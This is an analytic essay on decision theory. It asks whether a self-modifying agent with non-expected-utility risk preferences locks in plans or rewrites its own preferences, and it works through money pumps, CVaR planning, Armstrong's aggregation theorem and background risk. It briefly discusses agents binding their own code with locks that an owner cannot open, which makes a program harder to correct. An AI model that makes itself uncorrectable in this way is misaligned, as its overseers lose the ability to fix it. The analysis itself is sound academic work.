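An exploiter in a market would find it hard to charge an agent for editing itself, because he sees only which offers the agent accepts and cannot detect an edit to its memory until the coin has landed. He could demand $10 from anyone who holds B after heads, but an expected-utility agent that holds B would owe the same $10, so the charge would be for holding B rather than for binding.

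The machine's owner is better placed to charge an agent for binding itself. An owner can bill for processor time, require approval for every change to the code, or forbid changes altogether, which amounts to an infinite price. Another trading partner might inspect the agent's code and refuse to deal with programs that have made part of their own code unchangeable. Armstrong excluded this sort of social pressure when he argued that non-maximizers will turn into maximizers. An agent can also bind itself before it meets anyone who would charge for it, unless the charge was there from the beginning.

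These tolls give little support to the prediction that a self-modifying agent will come to maximize expected utility, because replacing r is an edit too. If the owner charges the same toll t for any edit, the agent pays t either for one lock that covers every two-coin tree or for the rewrite, but the rewrite also makes it give up its caution everywhere else. A toll high enough to stop the agent from binding itself would therefore also stop it from rewriting itself, so it would stay as it is and sometimes pay exploiters. The toll would push the agent towards expected utility only if it applied to locks and not to rewrites. An owner might have a reason for such a rule, since a program with a lock that nobody can open is harder to correct. But the prediction would then depend on the owner's policy rather than on the agent's incentive to remove its own weaknesses.

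Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) distinguishes two uses of money pumps. Philosophers use them to argue that rationality requires a given axiom, and writers on AI safety use them to argue that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. The second claim depends partly on how likely an agent is to face the tolled tree and how much it would lose there. In replies on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson saw no reason why consequentialism, meaning separability, should be less plausible for artificial agents than for others. That is hard to fault as a claim about what rationality requires, but we can't infer from it what a program will do when it can delete option A for a cent.

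Thornley gives an example of a commitment that requires no sacrifice. An agent with incomplete preferences, which cannot rank two options, might switch from one to the other and then to a slightly worse version of the first. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. He proves that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the whole decision tree, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

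The two-coin agent can't use this policy. Suppose it turns down the $5 lock, a lottery it values at 51.25, and the coin lands heads. It now values A at 30 and B at 25. Both are worse than the lottery it turned down, so the policy forbids both. Thornley's proof requires that the agent can steer towards a point where an acceptable option remains, but here the coin flip can leave it with none. An agent that violates independence needs a lock that overrides a preference, and such a lock may cost something.

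### One lock, a general lock or a rewrite

In the same exchange, Gustafsson also argued that avoiding money pumps cannot by itself justify a policy like Thornley's, because satisfying the axiom avoids them too. It cannot by itself justify locks either, because binding and rewriting both secure B on heads. The choice between them depends on their other drawbacks.

Suppose the agent expects n two-coin trees and m plain choices between A and B, and judges each problem by itself rather than valuing its total winnings as a single lottery, which would give other figures. A lock for one tree costs k, a general lock for all such trees costs G, and replacing r with risk neutrality costs R. The risk-neutral successor also takes B in every plain choice, and the original agent values B at $5 less than A.

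| Remedy | Total cost by the original agent's valuation |
|---|---|
| None, with no lock on sale | 8.75n |
| A new lock for each tree | kn |
| One general lock | G |
| Rewriting once | R + 5m |

With k at $1, G at $20 and R at $2, the totals come out as follows.

| Two-coin trees | Plain choices | No remedy | Lock per tree | General lock | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $43.75 | $5 | $20 | **$2** |
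| 5 | 5 | $43.75 | **$5** | $20 | $27 |
| 50 | 2 | $437.50 | $50 | $20 | **$12** |
| 50 | 10 | $437.50 | $50 | **$20** | $52 |

Single locks suit an agent that faces few decision trees. After 20 trees, the general lock is better, and it also beats rewriting if the agent expects four or more plain choices. Rewriting is best when plain choices are rare, because the agent then has little use for the caution it gave up.

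The $5 is a minimum, because the successor would also pay nearly $20 to swap A for B. An expected-utility successor cautious enough to keep A would also take A on heads, which costs $8.75 in every tree. This successor does no better than an agent with no remedy, except that it never pays an exploiter.

The longer an agent operates, the less the one-off prices matter. An agent that keeps meeting plain choices should therefore prefer a general lock at almost any G, provided that someone can write one that covers the trees it will meet. If nobody can, locking costs k for each tree and rewriting costs $5 for each plain choice. Rewriting is then cheaper only if the agent meets fewer than one plain choice for every five trees when a lock costs a dollar, or for every 500 trees when a lock costs a cent.

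## Computing and storing a plan for a risk-sensitive agent

An agent has to find its best plan before it can commit to it. In the two-coin tree this takes two lines of arithmetic, because the agent makes only one choice after heads. In longer trees the usual method is backward induction, which solves the tree from its end, but this method can fail to find the best plan for an agent that violates independence.

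### Two offers in a row

Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² chooses twice between A ($30 for sure) and B (a coin flip for $100 or nothing). Its utility is the total it wins. It sees the result of the first choice before making the second, so it has six plans.

| First choice | Second choice | Possible totals | REU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | $60 | 60 |
| A | B | $30 or $130, one half each | 55 |
| B | A either way | $30 or $130, one half each | 55 |
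| B | A after a win, B after a loss | $0 or $100, one quarter each; $130, one half | **63.75** |
| B | B after a win, A after a loss | $30, one half; $100 or $200, one quarter each | 53.75 |
| B | B either way | $0 or $200, one quarter each; $100, one half | 62.50 |

Backward induction misses the best plan. After a loss, the agent values A at 30 and B at 25, so it chooses A. After a win, A brings its total to $130 and B is worth 125, so it also chooses A. It then values B followed by A at 55 and A followed by A at 60, so it takes A twice.

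Crossing out options in this way is safe for an expected-utility agent because what happens after a win adds the same amount to both plans, so it can't change which one ranks higher. Under REU, it can change the ranking. The half chance of $130 has the same role here as C in the two-coin tree. After a loss, A is therefore worth $5 more than B if the agent considers only the remaining outcomes, but $8.75 less as part of the whole plan.

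To carry out the best plan, the agent must remember whether it won, and after a loss it must take B although it would prefer A by $5. An agent that could bind itself but not remember the first result would take B twice, for a value of 62.50. An agent that could remember but not bind itself would foresee its later choices and take A twice, for a value of 60.

The agent could instead compare every plan as a whole, but the number of plans grows from 42 for three offers to 3,263,442 for five and about 2.7 × 10²⁰⁸ for ten. Backward induction would work if the agent used the local utility function of its best plan, but it must already know the best plan to derive that function.

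### Cooperation between earlier and later selves

Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, looks for a compromise between comparing every plan and choosing afresh at each point. He treats the agent at each choice as a separate self with its own preferences, and asks how far these selves must cooperate to avoid a dominated plan. A plan is dominated if some other available plan never does worse and sometimes does better.

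His first example shows what happens without cooperation. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, and the agent dislikes unknown odds. Someone will toss a coin and draw a ball. The agent can bet now and receive 100 on "heads and black" or "tails and yellow", plus a small sure bonus ε. The coin makes the chance of winning exactly one third, whatever the urn contains. Or the agent can wait for the coin toss and then choose a colour. A bet on red pays 100 if the ball is red. A bet on black after heads, or on yellow after tails, pays 100 if the ball is that colour, plus a sure bonus of 2ε.

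A sophisticated agent foresees that it will choose red after the coin toss, because only red has known odds. It therefore values waiting at 100/3 and takes the first bet, which it values at 100/3 + ε. But waiting and then choosing black after heads and yellow after tails wins in the same cases as the first bet and has twice the bonus. The agent gives up ε for a commitment, much as the agent with the two coins pays $5 for the lock.

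In Jaffray's weakest form of cooperation, "justifiable choice", each self agrees only to avoid choices that belong to no undominated plan. To find undominated plans, he assigns made-up positive probabilities to the events and finds the plan with the highest average gain, which backward induction can compute. He repeats this with other probabilities, keeps only the branches that these plans use, and lets a sophisticated agent choose among them. This agent never falls for a money pump or pays to avoid information. In the two-coin tree it refuses the lock, which belongs to no undominated plan, but it still takes A after heads and ends up with 47.50.

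Justifiable choice can still lead to a dominated plan. In a second example, with eight possible events, each choice belongs to some undominated plan, but the choices come from different plans and their combination is dominated.

His stronger procedure lets the selves choose only between whole continuations of the plans already found, so the result is always undominated. An earlier self can replace a later self's choice if the earlier self prefers the resulting plan as a whole. In another version, the later self accepts a replacement only if its loss, by its own valuation, is within a fixed limit. That limit would have to be at least $5 in both the two-coin tree and the two-offer problem. If no plan is acceptable to every self, the procedure fails.

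Each set of made-up probabilities requires one backward pass through the tree, but Jaffray gives no bound on how many sets the agent should try and doesn't guarantee that it will find the best plan. For example, taking A twice is undominated because it beats every other plan when both coins lose, but the agent values it $3.75 below the best plan. The procedure finds the best plan only if some set of made-up probabilities leads to it, such as one in which the second coin usually lands the opposite way to the first.

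### One threshold for CVaR

For an agent that maximizes the CVaR of its total, there is a method that does find the best plan. The mathematicians Bäuerle and Ott published it in 2011, and Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, describe how it works. It uses another way of writing CVaR at level α, the average of the worst fraction α of results:

CVaR = the highest value, over all thresholds b, of b − (1/α) × (average shortfall below b)

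The shortfall is b minus the total, or zero if the total reaches b. For a given plan, the best b is the plan's α-quantile, the lowest total t for which the agent's chance of getting t or less is at least α.

The agent can therefore search for the plan and the threshold together:

1. Fix a threshold b.
2. Add the running total, meaning what the agent has won so far, to the state (the information on which a choice may depend).
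3. Find the plan with the smallest average shortfall below b by backward induction. This works because the shortfall is an ordinary utility function with its sign reversed.
4. Repeat for other values of b and keep the best result.

With α at two thirds, CVaR treats the two offers much as r(p) = p² does. A single A is worth 30 and a single B is worth 25, but A twice is worth 60 and B twice is worth 62.50. The best plan, which takes A after a win and B after a loss, is now worth 70.

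| Threshold b | Plan with the smallest average shortfall | Average shortfall | b − 1.5 × shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | A twice | 0 | 60 |
| $80 | A twice, tied with others | 20 | 50 |
| $100 | B, then B after a loss (either after a win) | 25 | 62.50 |
| $130 | B, then A after a win and B after a loss | 40 | **70** |
| $200 | B twice | 100 | 50 |

The value peaks at b = $60, falls, and then rises to a higher peak at b = $130. An agent that started near $60 and changed b only while the value improved would settle on the plan of choosing A twice, so it has to try the whole range of b.

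After a loss, the agent has nothing. Measured from the $130 threshold, A leaves a shortfall of $100, while B leaves $30 or $130, an average of $80, so the agent takes B. If it chooses the threshold again, the best b for A is $30, which makes A worth $30. B is worth $25, so the agent takes A. To keep to its plan, the agent must therefore hold the threshold at $130 instead of choosing a new one at each step. A lock for this agent has to protect the threshold, the running total and the instruction to use them.

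The fixed threshold turns the agent into an expected-utility maximizer within one decision tree. The agent could make the same choices by adjusting its CVaR level after each outcome. Moghimi and Ku give a formula for the level at which the agent would make each later choice in the best plan. In the two-offer problem, the level starts at two thirds, rises to 1 after a loss and falls to one third after a win. At level 1, CVaR is the plain average, so the agent prefers B's average of $50 to A's $30. At one third, B adds nothing to what the agent already has, so it takes A.

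An equivalent definition of CVaR, given for multi-step plans in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), explains why the level moves. CVaR at level α is the average total when an imaginary opponent changes the odds to hurt the agent, but can multiply the probability of any complete path by at most 1/α. Here the limit is 1.5. The opponent uses all of it on the first coin, raising the chance of a loss from a half to three quarters, so after a loss the second coin is fair. If the agent re-evaluates its choice after a loss, the opponent can again multiply probabilities by up to 1.5, so B looks worse than it did from the start.

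### Storing the level of caution instead

If knowing the right level of caution is enough to make each choice, the agent could store that level instead of its running total. The level lies between 0 and 1, whereas a running total may have no upper limit. A 2015 method by Chow and colleagues was supposed to produce one table of choices, indexed by state and current level, that would be right for every starting level.

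This method does not work in general. Hau and colleagues found counterexamples in 2023, and Godbout and Durand explain the failure in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025). In their example, the agent starts at level one half, and a random step leads with equal probability to one of two states, only one of which offers a choice of actions. The method keeps the level at one half in both states and selects an action for that level. But if the agent takes this action, the worst half of the results all come from the state where it has a choice, so the correct level there is 1, and at level 1 the same table gives a different action. The method therefore overstates the CVaR of the plan it recommends. Godbout and Durand prove that this kind of calculation can overstate a plan's CVaR but never understate it.

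They use the same example to show that no table of this kind can be right for all starting levels. Agents that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are all at level 0.5 when they reach the state where they must choose, yet each needs a different action there. This one example proves the claim, but it doesn't establish how often the conflict occurs in practice. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each desired level of caution, as the threshold method already does.

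### Committed and re-deciding pension savers

Investors face a larger version of the same choice about b. Dang and Chen (2026), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, model a worker who saves for retirement and regularly divides the money between a broad share index and a safe asset. The worker cannot borrow or sell short, and the model's parameters come from 88 years of inflation-adjusted US market data. The worker wants high average final wealth and a high CVaR.

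A precommitted investor chooses the threshold once, at the start. A time-consistent (here, sophisticated) investor foresees choosing a new threshold at every date. Dang and Chen restate a proof that if such an investor starts with a lump sum and adds nothing, the share of wealth in the index at each date does not depend on the investor's wealth. Someone who has lost half the money invests in the same proportions as someone who has doubled it, because doubling every possible outcome also doubles the best threshold. Similarly, the agent in the two-offer problem takes A when it decides afresh, whether it has won $100 or nothing.

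An alternative risk measure is the buffered probability of exceedance, or bPoE. The investor names a disaster level in dollars, say $100,000, and bPoE is the share of worst cases whose average is exactly that amount. The disaster level stays fixed even if the investor re-decides at every date. With matching settings, CVaR and bPoE lead to the same set of best portfolios for precommitted investors, but not for time-consistent ones. At the same average wealth, the bPoE strategy did better than the CVaR strategy on both risk measures and at the 5th and 95th percentiles, but its median was noticeably lower. The time-consistent bPoE strategy also stayed close to its precommitted version, so an agent whose risk measure contains a fixed sum of money may have less need to lock in its plan.

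Dang and Chen argue that the precommitted CVaR strategy is easy to carry out too. If the investor treats the threshold as a fixed target, the strategy also maximizes average wealth minus a penalty for falling short of the target, and an investor who adopts this new goal has no reason to deviate later. But an investor who still cares about CVaR can recompute the threshold after a bad year and will then want to deviate, so something has to keep the target in place.

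### Making any plan look consistent

Instead of holding a number fixed, one could look for attitudes to risk at each step that make the plan best at every point. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, report a known limit on this approach. It applies when the attitude at each step depends only on the probabilities of outcomes and meets the usual conditions for a "coherent" risk measure, as CVaR and the p² rule over dollars both do. These attitudes combine into one of the same kind toward the total only if the agent cares about just the average or just the worst outcome. So no such set of steps exists for the agent with r(p) = p².

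Shapiro and Li avoid this problem by building the attitudes from the plan. At each point they compare the plan with every alternative, but only on events in which the alternative does no better at that step. On those events the plan scores zero and no alternative scores better, so the plan is best at every point. The construction requires only that no alternative beats the plan in every case.

In the two-offer problem, this method makes B the right choice after a loss by looking only at the cases in which the coin pays $100, but it could also justify A by looking only at those in which the coin pays nothing. It can make almost any plan consistent, so it doesn't help the agent choose one. Shapiro and Li note that the attitudes they construct depend on the plan as well as the odds. The levels of caution that Moghimi and Ku derive are more informative, because they come from the CVaR the agent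 started with.

### From a threshold to a whole function

The agent with r(p) = p² needs more than one threshold, because its rule is a spectral risk measure, a weighted mixture of CVaRs at different levels, and each level has its own threshold. (With utility equal to dollars, it is the rule that Moghimi and Ku call the dual power risk measure, with exponent 2.) The agent therefore has to search for a whole concave function, the local utility function of its best plan. But the state still needs to include only the running total and, if later rewards are discounted, the discount that applies so far.

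Moghimi and Ku's algorithm takes the current plan, derives the utility function from its distribution of totals, finds the best plan for that function, and repeats. They prove that the agent's valuation never falls from one round to the next, but not that it reaches the maximum. Searching through all possible functions would require adding every threshold to the state, which they consider impractical.

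In the two-offer problem, the algorithm can stop before it reaches the best plan. The function derived from "A twice" rises steeply up to $60 and is flat above it. A twice is the best plan for that function, so an agent that starts with A twice stays there, with a value of 60. B twice is also the best plan for its own function, so an agent that starts there stays at 62.50. The agent reaches the best plan, with a value of 63.75, only if it starts with that plan or with one that pays $30 or $130.

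Moghimi and Ku tested the method with neural networks that learn from experience. One task was trading an asset whose price tends to return to its average. The table gives the average and standard deviation of results on the rule with p² over repeated training runs.

| What the agent learned to maximize | Value under r(p) = p² |
|---|---|
| Average result, standard algorithm | 0.21 ± 0.14 |
| Average result, their algorithm | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
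| The rule with p² itself | 0.46 ± 0.02 |
| Half average result, half CVaR at 0.2 | 0.48 ± 0.02 |

Most of the improvement over the standard algorithm came from their algorithm rather than the change of goal, since their agent reached 0.43 when it maximized only the average. The agent trained on the rule with p² also did slightly worse than one trained on a different rule, so the noise of learning mattered about as much as the goal here.

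They also compared agents that maximize the CVaR of the total with agents that apply CVaR afresh at every step. At level 0.5 the first kind did better, with a CVaR of 0.27 against 0.14. At level 0.2 the second kind did slightly better, with −0.17 against −0.21, although both figures vary by 0.03 or 0.04 between runs. In a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind, the methods mostly differed less from each other than training runs did. Holding to one plan is better in theory, but the size of the gain in learned systems is uncertain.

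### A certificate for the wrong problem

Some planners use exact probabilities instead of learning. *Long-Term Sequential Decision Making Under Risk* (Mirzanejad, Bourdache and Mouaddib, 2026) gives a method that evaluates the total from the start and covers rules with r(p) = p^β, so the agent with p² is the case β = 2. In the paper's introductory example, a plan that pays for protection gives 20 with probability 0.99 and −110 otherwise, while a plan without protection gives 40 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise. The agent with p² values these plans at 17.4 and 13.4, so it buys protection, whereas a risk-neutral agent values them at 18.7 and 26 and chooses the plan without protection.

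The method first summarizes each distribution of totals by K averages, one for each slice of the distribution from the best results to the worst. It then works backward through the problem, choosing at every state the action whose summary has the highest value. It computes the distribution of totals for the resulting plan almost exactly, then tries changes to the plan one at a time and keeps those that raise its value as measured from the start. It reports the gap between the plan's value and an upper bound, and certifies the plan if the gap is small enough.

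The backward pass has the same fault as ordinary backward induction. In the two-offer problem, it chooses A after a loss because 30 is more than 25, and so ends up choosing A both times. Changing one choice at a time doesn't help, because switching the first choice to B while the second stays at A lowers the value to 55. The reported gap would be close to zero, although another plan is worth $3.75 more. Mirzanejad and colleagues do say that their certificate is a formal guarantee only for the summarized problem.

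The same thing seems to have happened in one of their own tests, a betting game with ten rounds. The player starts with 5 chips and can bet up to 5 in each round. A bet wins its own amount with probability 0.7 and ten times that amount with probability 0.05, and is otherwise lost. The cost is 100 minus the final number of chips. For CVaR over the worst fifth of results, the method certified a plan with a cost of exactly 95 in every case, the same as never betting. An earlier planner by Rigter and colleagues does better on both measures, with a cost of 91.79 in the worst fifth and 75.33 on average. Any single bet loses in more than a fifth of cases, so a planner that works backward from the last round chooses no bet there, and then none in any earlier round.

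The method did better on other problems. In an inventory problem with ten periods, its cost in the worst 2% of cases was about 3.4% below that of the best of Rigter and colleagues' CVaR planners. On four small grid mazes with a horizon of 20 steps, it beat an earlier learning method on CVaR at levels of 0.1 and above, typically by 5 to 10 points, and took between 1.4 seconds and three and a half minutes. It did worse at levels 0.05 and 0.01. Mirzanejad and colleagues also report that it was hundreds of times faster at the higher levels, but this compares its solving time with the other method's training time.

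### How the costs grow

The best plan for a convex r depends only on which offer the agent has reached and its running total, so it can be stored in a table with one entry for each combination.

| Offers of A or B | Possible plans | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 35 |
| 10 | about 2.7 × 10²⁰⁸ | 220 |

For 100 offers the table has fewer than 50,000 entries, because every total is a multiple of $10. Each entry is one bit, A or B, so the whole plan takes about six kilobytes. Grand-Clément warns that a plan based on the full history can require keeping track of everything that has happened. The agent can avoid this by tracking only the running total, at least when it cares only about the sum.

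Finding the plan takes more work than storing it. For CVaR, the best threshold is one of the possible final totals, and after 100 offers there are at most 1,001 of them. Filling in the table once for each total takes about 50 million small calculations, and this count grows with the cube of the number of offers. If the agent must also track something besides the total, such as its position in a maze, the table and the number of calculations both grow in proportion to the number of values it can take.

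When payoffs are not round numbers, the running total is continuous and the agent has to round it. Mirzanejad and colleagues show that rounding each reward to a grid with c points per dollar changes the value of an H-step plan by at most H/(2c) dollars. With 20 steps and a one-cent grid, that is at most 10 cents. Computing the distribution of totals for one fixed plan takes time proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, states, possible next states and grid points. One backward pass with K slices takes time roughly proportional to the product of K and the numbers of steps, states, actions and next states.

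An expected-utility successor doesn't have to search for a threshold or a function, because it already has its utility function and needs only one backward pass. If it is risk-neutral, it can also ignore what it has already won. The same is true if it has the exponential utility function that Forethought recommends, because past winnings multiply the rest of its calculation by the same factor for every option. With most other curved functions, such as a logarithm of total wealth, it has to keep the running total.

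## What happens to risk aversion when one plan covers many gambles

An agent that follows one plan for its total winnings compares whole plans instead of comparing A with B at each offer. Risks that look large one at a time partly cancel in the total, so if the plan covers many gambles, r may have little effect on what the agent does, even though binding leaves r unchanged.

### The lower of two draws

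With r(p) = p², the REU formula weights each extra dollar by the square of the chance of getting it, which is also the chance that two independent draws from the lottery both reach that dollar. So the agent values a lottery at the average of the lower of two draws. Two draws from B both pay $100 one time in four, so the agent values B at $25.

The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them. Writing X and X′ for the two draws,

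REU = (mean of X) − ½ × (average size of X − X′)

Now let X be the total of n independent gambles, each with mean m and standard deviation s.

1. The total has mean nm and variance ns².
2. The gap X − X′ has mean zero and variance 2ns², and for large n it is roughly normal.
3. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Here that is √(2/π) × s√(2n) = 2s√(n/π).
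4. Half of this comes off the mean, so the total is worth about nm − s√(n/π).

Dividing by n gives the value per gamble:

m − s/√(πn)

The risk penalty per gamble shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of gambles. Gamble B has a mean and a standard deviation of $50. When one plan covers n copies of B, the exact value per copy is 50 × (1 − q) dollars, where q is the chance that 2n fair coins land with exactly n heads.

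| Gambles in the plan, all B | Exact value per gamble | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 | 21.79 |
| 2 | 31.25 | 30.05 |
| 10 | 41.19 | 41.08 |
| 100 | 47.18 | 47.18 |
| 1,000 | 49.11 | 49.11 |

A is worth 30 each time, so two gambles are already enough to change the choice, as in the two-offer problem.

Without a lock, the sophisticated agent takes A all 100 times, just as it did with two offers, and ends up with $3,000. If it took B every time, the chance of ending up with less than that would be about 1 in 62,000. At the start, the agent values that plan at $4,718, so locking it in is worth up to $1,718 to the agent. However, the locked agent chooses almost as a risk-neutral one would.

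### Armstrong's theorem

Armstrong had shown several years before his post on stable preferences that this does not depend on p². Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, keeps the other three axioms and fixes a utility function in advance. He replaces independence with two weaker conditions:

- A lottery whose standard deviation is small enough compared with its mean is worth nearly as much as its mean for certain. (For any margin ε, some ratio δ exists such that a lottery with mean μ and standard deviation below δμ is worth more than a sure (1 − ε)μ.)
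- The agent does not love risk, so it never values a lottery above its mean.

Suppose the agent knows it will be offered n independent lotteries, each with the same positive mean β and a standard deviation below some fixed limit K. For any ε > 0, it must accept at least (1 − ε)n of them if n is large enough. The total has mean nβ and a standard deviation below K√n, so for large n the first condition makes the whole set worth more than (1 − ε)nβ. If the agent refused more than εn of the lotteries, its total would have a mean of at most (1 − ε)nβ, which by the second condition is worse than accepting them all. Armstrong extends the result to lotteries with different means, as long as every mean exceeds β.

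The agent with p² meets both conditions, since its penalty for risk is never more than the standard deviation divided by √3. No plan is worth more than its mean, and each choice of A instead of B lowers the mean by $20. A plan for 100 offers that is at least as good as always choosing B can therefore include, on average, no more than 14 choices of A.

Armstrong's summary is that "expected utility sneaks in via aggregation", but this happens only if the agent evaluates the lotteries together. A commenter under the post notes that the conditions don't rule out Allais's pattern in a single choice, and an agent that judges each offer separately can keep refusing B forever.

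### The rest of a life as background risk

An agent choosing between A and B may also face many other risks. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) theory has to count them. In expected-utility theory, replacing several outcomes with a single outcome that has their average utility never changes a choice. In REU it can, because it changes how spread out the lottery is. Buchak therefore applies the theory to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. But $1 million is not a final outcome, since a person who receives it may still fall ill or lose the money.

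Thoma and Weisberg test this on Allais's problem with Buchak's illustrative numbers: r(p) = p², and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Without other risks, the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901, so the agent takes the million. They then replace each sum's utility with a normal distribution centered on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sure million falls to 0.887, which is 1 − 0.2/√π, and the gamble falls only to 0.900. The agent now takes the gamble in both of Allais's pairs, as an expected-utility maximizer with these utilities would.

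Replacing the exponent 2 with another value does not restore Allais's pattern at that standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to almost 2.9 restore it, but then an ordinary life would have to turn out ten standard deviations worse than expected to cancel the benefit of a million dollars, which Thoma and Weisberg find implausible. They also try making richer lives less uncertain, but again only narrow combinations of values restore the pattern.

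The two-coin agent's caution is just as fragile. Suppose it faces one choice between A and B, and the rest of its wealth is uncertain, normally distributed and independent of both gambles. The agent is indifferent between A and B when the standard deviation of that wealth is 10√π, or about $18, and takes B when it is larger.

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, answers partly by changing the model. She argues that utilities of 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million make the larger prize too attractive, since someone with logarithmic utility and less than about $340,000 would value it at less than twice the smaller one. She also thinks the uncertainty should be skewed, because a millionaire's life will probably go well, with a small chance of going badly, while a life without the million will probably be fine, with a small chance of being great. With these changes, the risk function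 p² produces Allais's pattern at spreads of up to 0.17. She calls such models speculative because nobody knows how people see these sums.

Her other reply is that people treat the million in the thought experiment as final. If so, their reasoning is sound and REU describes it. If they really face a million risky lives, they are misapplying that reasoning, and REU is right not to endorse their choice. This defends the theory well but concedes the point that matters for a program. Thoma and Weisberg report Buchak's own remark that, on plausible assumptions, REU and expected-utility maximizers choose much alike once they take everything into account. They infer that an agent too limited to do so should use expected utility on small problems, because the results come closer to what REU would recommend for the whole. By that argument, an REU agent has a reason, by REU's own standard, to become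 risk-neutral about small sums.

### What Border and Segal prove

Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, prove a similar result for a single unlikely event. They assume that the agent is dynamically consistent in Machina's sense, which means it still counts the branches that did not happen, and that its preferences are differentiable, which means they vary smoothly with the probabilities. After an event of low probability, such an agent's preferences are close to expected-utility ones, and they become arbitrarily close as that probability shrinks. The theorem does not cover long series of gambles or what the agent does after likely events.

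The two-coin tree shows why this holds. If heads has a small chance h, the agent's choice after heads changes the whole lottery only slightly, and a smooth curve is nearly straight over small changes. If tails pays $100, the bound agent is indifferent after heads between B and a sure payment of 100 × (1 − 0.75h)/(2 − h).

| Chance of heads | Sure payment as good as B |
|---|---|
| 100% (no tails branch) | $25.00 |
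| 50% | $41.67 |
| 10% | $48.68 |
| 1% | $49.87 |

If tails, the likely branch, pays nothing, the bound agent treats B as worth $25 after heads, however unlikely heads was. The slope of p² at zero is zero, so the linear approximation to the agent's valuation is flat and can't be used to rank gambles. An agent with almost nothing to lose and a rare chance of a gain therefore keeps all its risk aversion about that gain.

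How an agent updates also matters. Segal's *Dynamic consistency and reference points* (1997) shows that preferences at every point in a tree can be dynamically consistent and treat compound lotteries by their overall probabilities without converging to expected utility on unlikely branches. Only one of the agent's indifference curves has to be straight, and the others can have any shape.

### Where caution survives

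Averaging works because independent gambles offset each other. If one coin decides all 100 gambles, a plan to take B every time pays $10,000 or nothing, which is worth $25 per gamble to the agent, so it takes A every time. Even mild correlation limits the effect of averaging. If the correlation between any two gambles is 0.1 and the total is roughly normally distributed, B is worth about $40.70 per gamble over 100 gambles and never more than about $41, however many gambles the agent adds.

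The agent can also remain risk-averse about a single gamble if its stake is large enough compared with the others. Suppose the agent faces 100 ordinary Bs, whose total has a standard deviation of $500, and one choice between a coin flip for a large prize and 30% of that prize for sure. It takes the flip if the prize is below about $2,800 and the sure payment if it is above. In general, the agent takes the sure payment in this kind of choice when the prize is more than 5.6 times the standard deviation of everything else.

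Compounding breaks Armstrong's assumption that the standard deviations stay below a fixed limit, because the stakes grow with wealth. Take the coin game from *On The Independence Axiom*, with its gains of 50% and losses of 40%. The lower of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. So for each dollar the agent starts with, staking everything for n rounds is worth at most

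[½(√1.5 + √0.6)]²ⁿ ≈ 0.9993ⁿ

This is less than the dollar itself however long the game lasts, even though average wealth keeps growing. If the agent stakes the same share of its wealth in every round of a long game, the best share is a half, the same as for an expected-utility agent whose utility is the square root of wealth. A growth-maximizer would stake a quarter, and a risk-neutral agent would stake everything. So in this game, an agent that makes one plan for the whole future is still substantially risk-averse.

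The length of the plan matters too. The table shows how many Bs a plan must cover before it beats the same number of sure payments.

| Each sure payment | Gambles needed |
|---|---|
| $30 | 2 |
| $40 | 8 |
| $45 | 32 |
| $49 | 796 |

Few real plans will cover a lifetime. Wakker's *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (1997) finds resolute choice intractable when every past branch counts, and follows Machina in ignoring old branches whose effect on the future has faded. The choice of how much a plan covers also determines how cautious the agent will be. *Dynamic Choice and Nonexpected Utility* (1998) is stricter. Under its consistency requirements, an agent with rank-dependent preferences may depart from expected utility in at most one stage of a tree.

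### What the lock protects in practice

Given these results, rewriting its preferences to become risk-neutral costs the agent less if it values its total winnings. When it judged each plain choice between A and B by itself, the cost was $5 per choice. If it values the total instead, the cost for two choices is $1.25, the difference in value between the best plan and taking B twice. For 100 choices, the cost is at most $2.82 per choice, because no plan can be worth more than $5,000.

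The two agents still behave slightly differently. For 100 independent swaps of A for B, the bound agent will pay up to $17.18 per swap, while the risk-neutral successor will pay up to $20.

The original agent and its successor disagree again when the stakes are large. If the agent with 100 ordinary Bs also chooses between $30,000 and a coin flip for $100,000, the successor takes the flip, which the original agent values at about $4,860 less than the sure payment. A lock that preserves r matters for choices like this one, for gambles that win or lose together, and for games where wealth compounds. For a long run of small independent bets, the agent gives up little by rewriting its risk preferences.

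## Decision trees the agent did not foresee

The locks, thresholds and stored plans described so far all depend on the agent knowing its decision tree. But nobody can list in advance every offer a program will receive, and an unforeseen offer can lead the agent with r(p) = p² to a sure loss even if it plans carefully for everything it knows about.

### A loss built from surprises

The agent holds A-or-C, which pays $30 on heads and $100 on tails. Someone offers to replace A with B for $5, and the agent expects no further offers. It values B-or-C less the fee at 51.25 and A-or-C at 47.50, so it pays. The coin lands heads, and someone unexpectedly offers to swap B back to A for another $1. Evaluating the options afresh, the agent values B less $5 at 20 and A less $6 at 24, so it accepts.

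| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses both swaps | $30 | $100 |
| Accepts every swap it is offered | $24 | $95 |

The agent loses $6 on heads and $5 on tails. The two-fee scheme ended in much the same way, but a sophisticated agent escaped it by predicting its own second swap, and here it has no second swap to predict. Gustafsson calls an agent myopic if it treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, and every agent is myopic in this way about offers it has not imagined.

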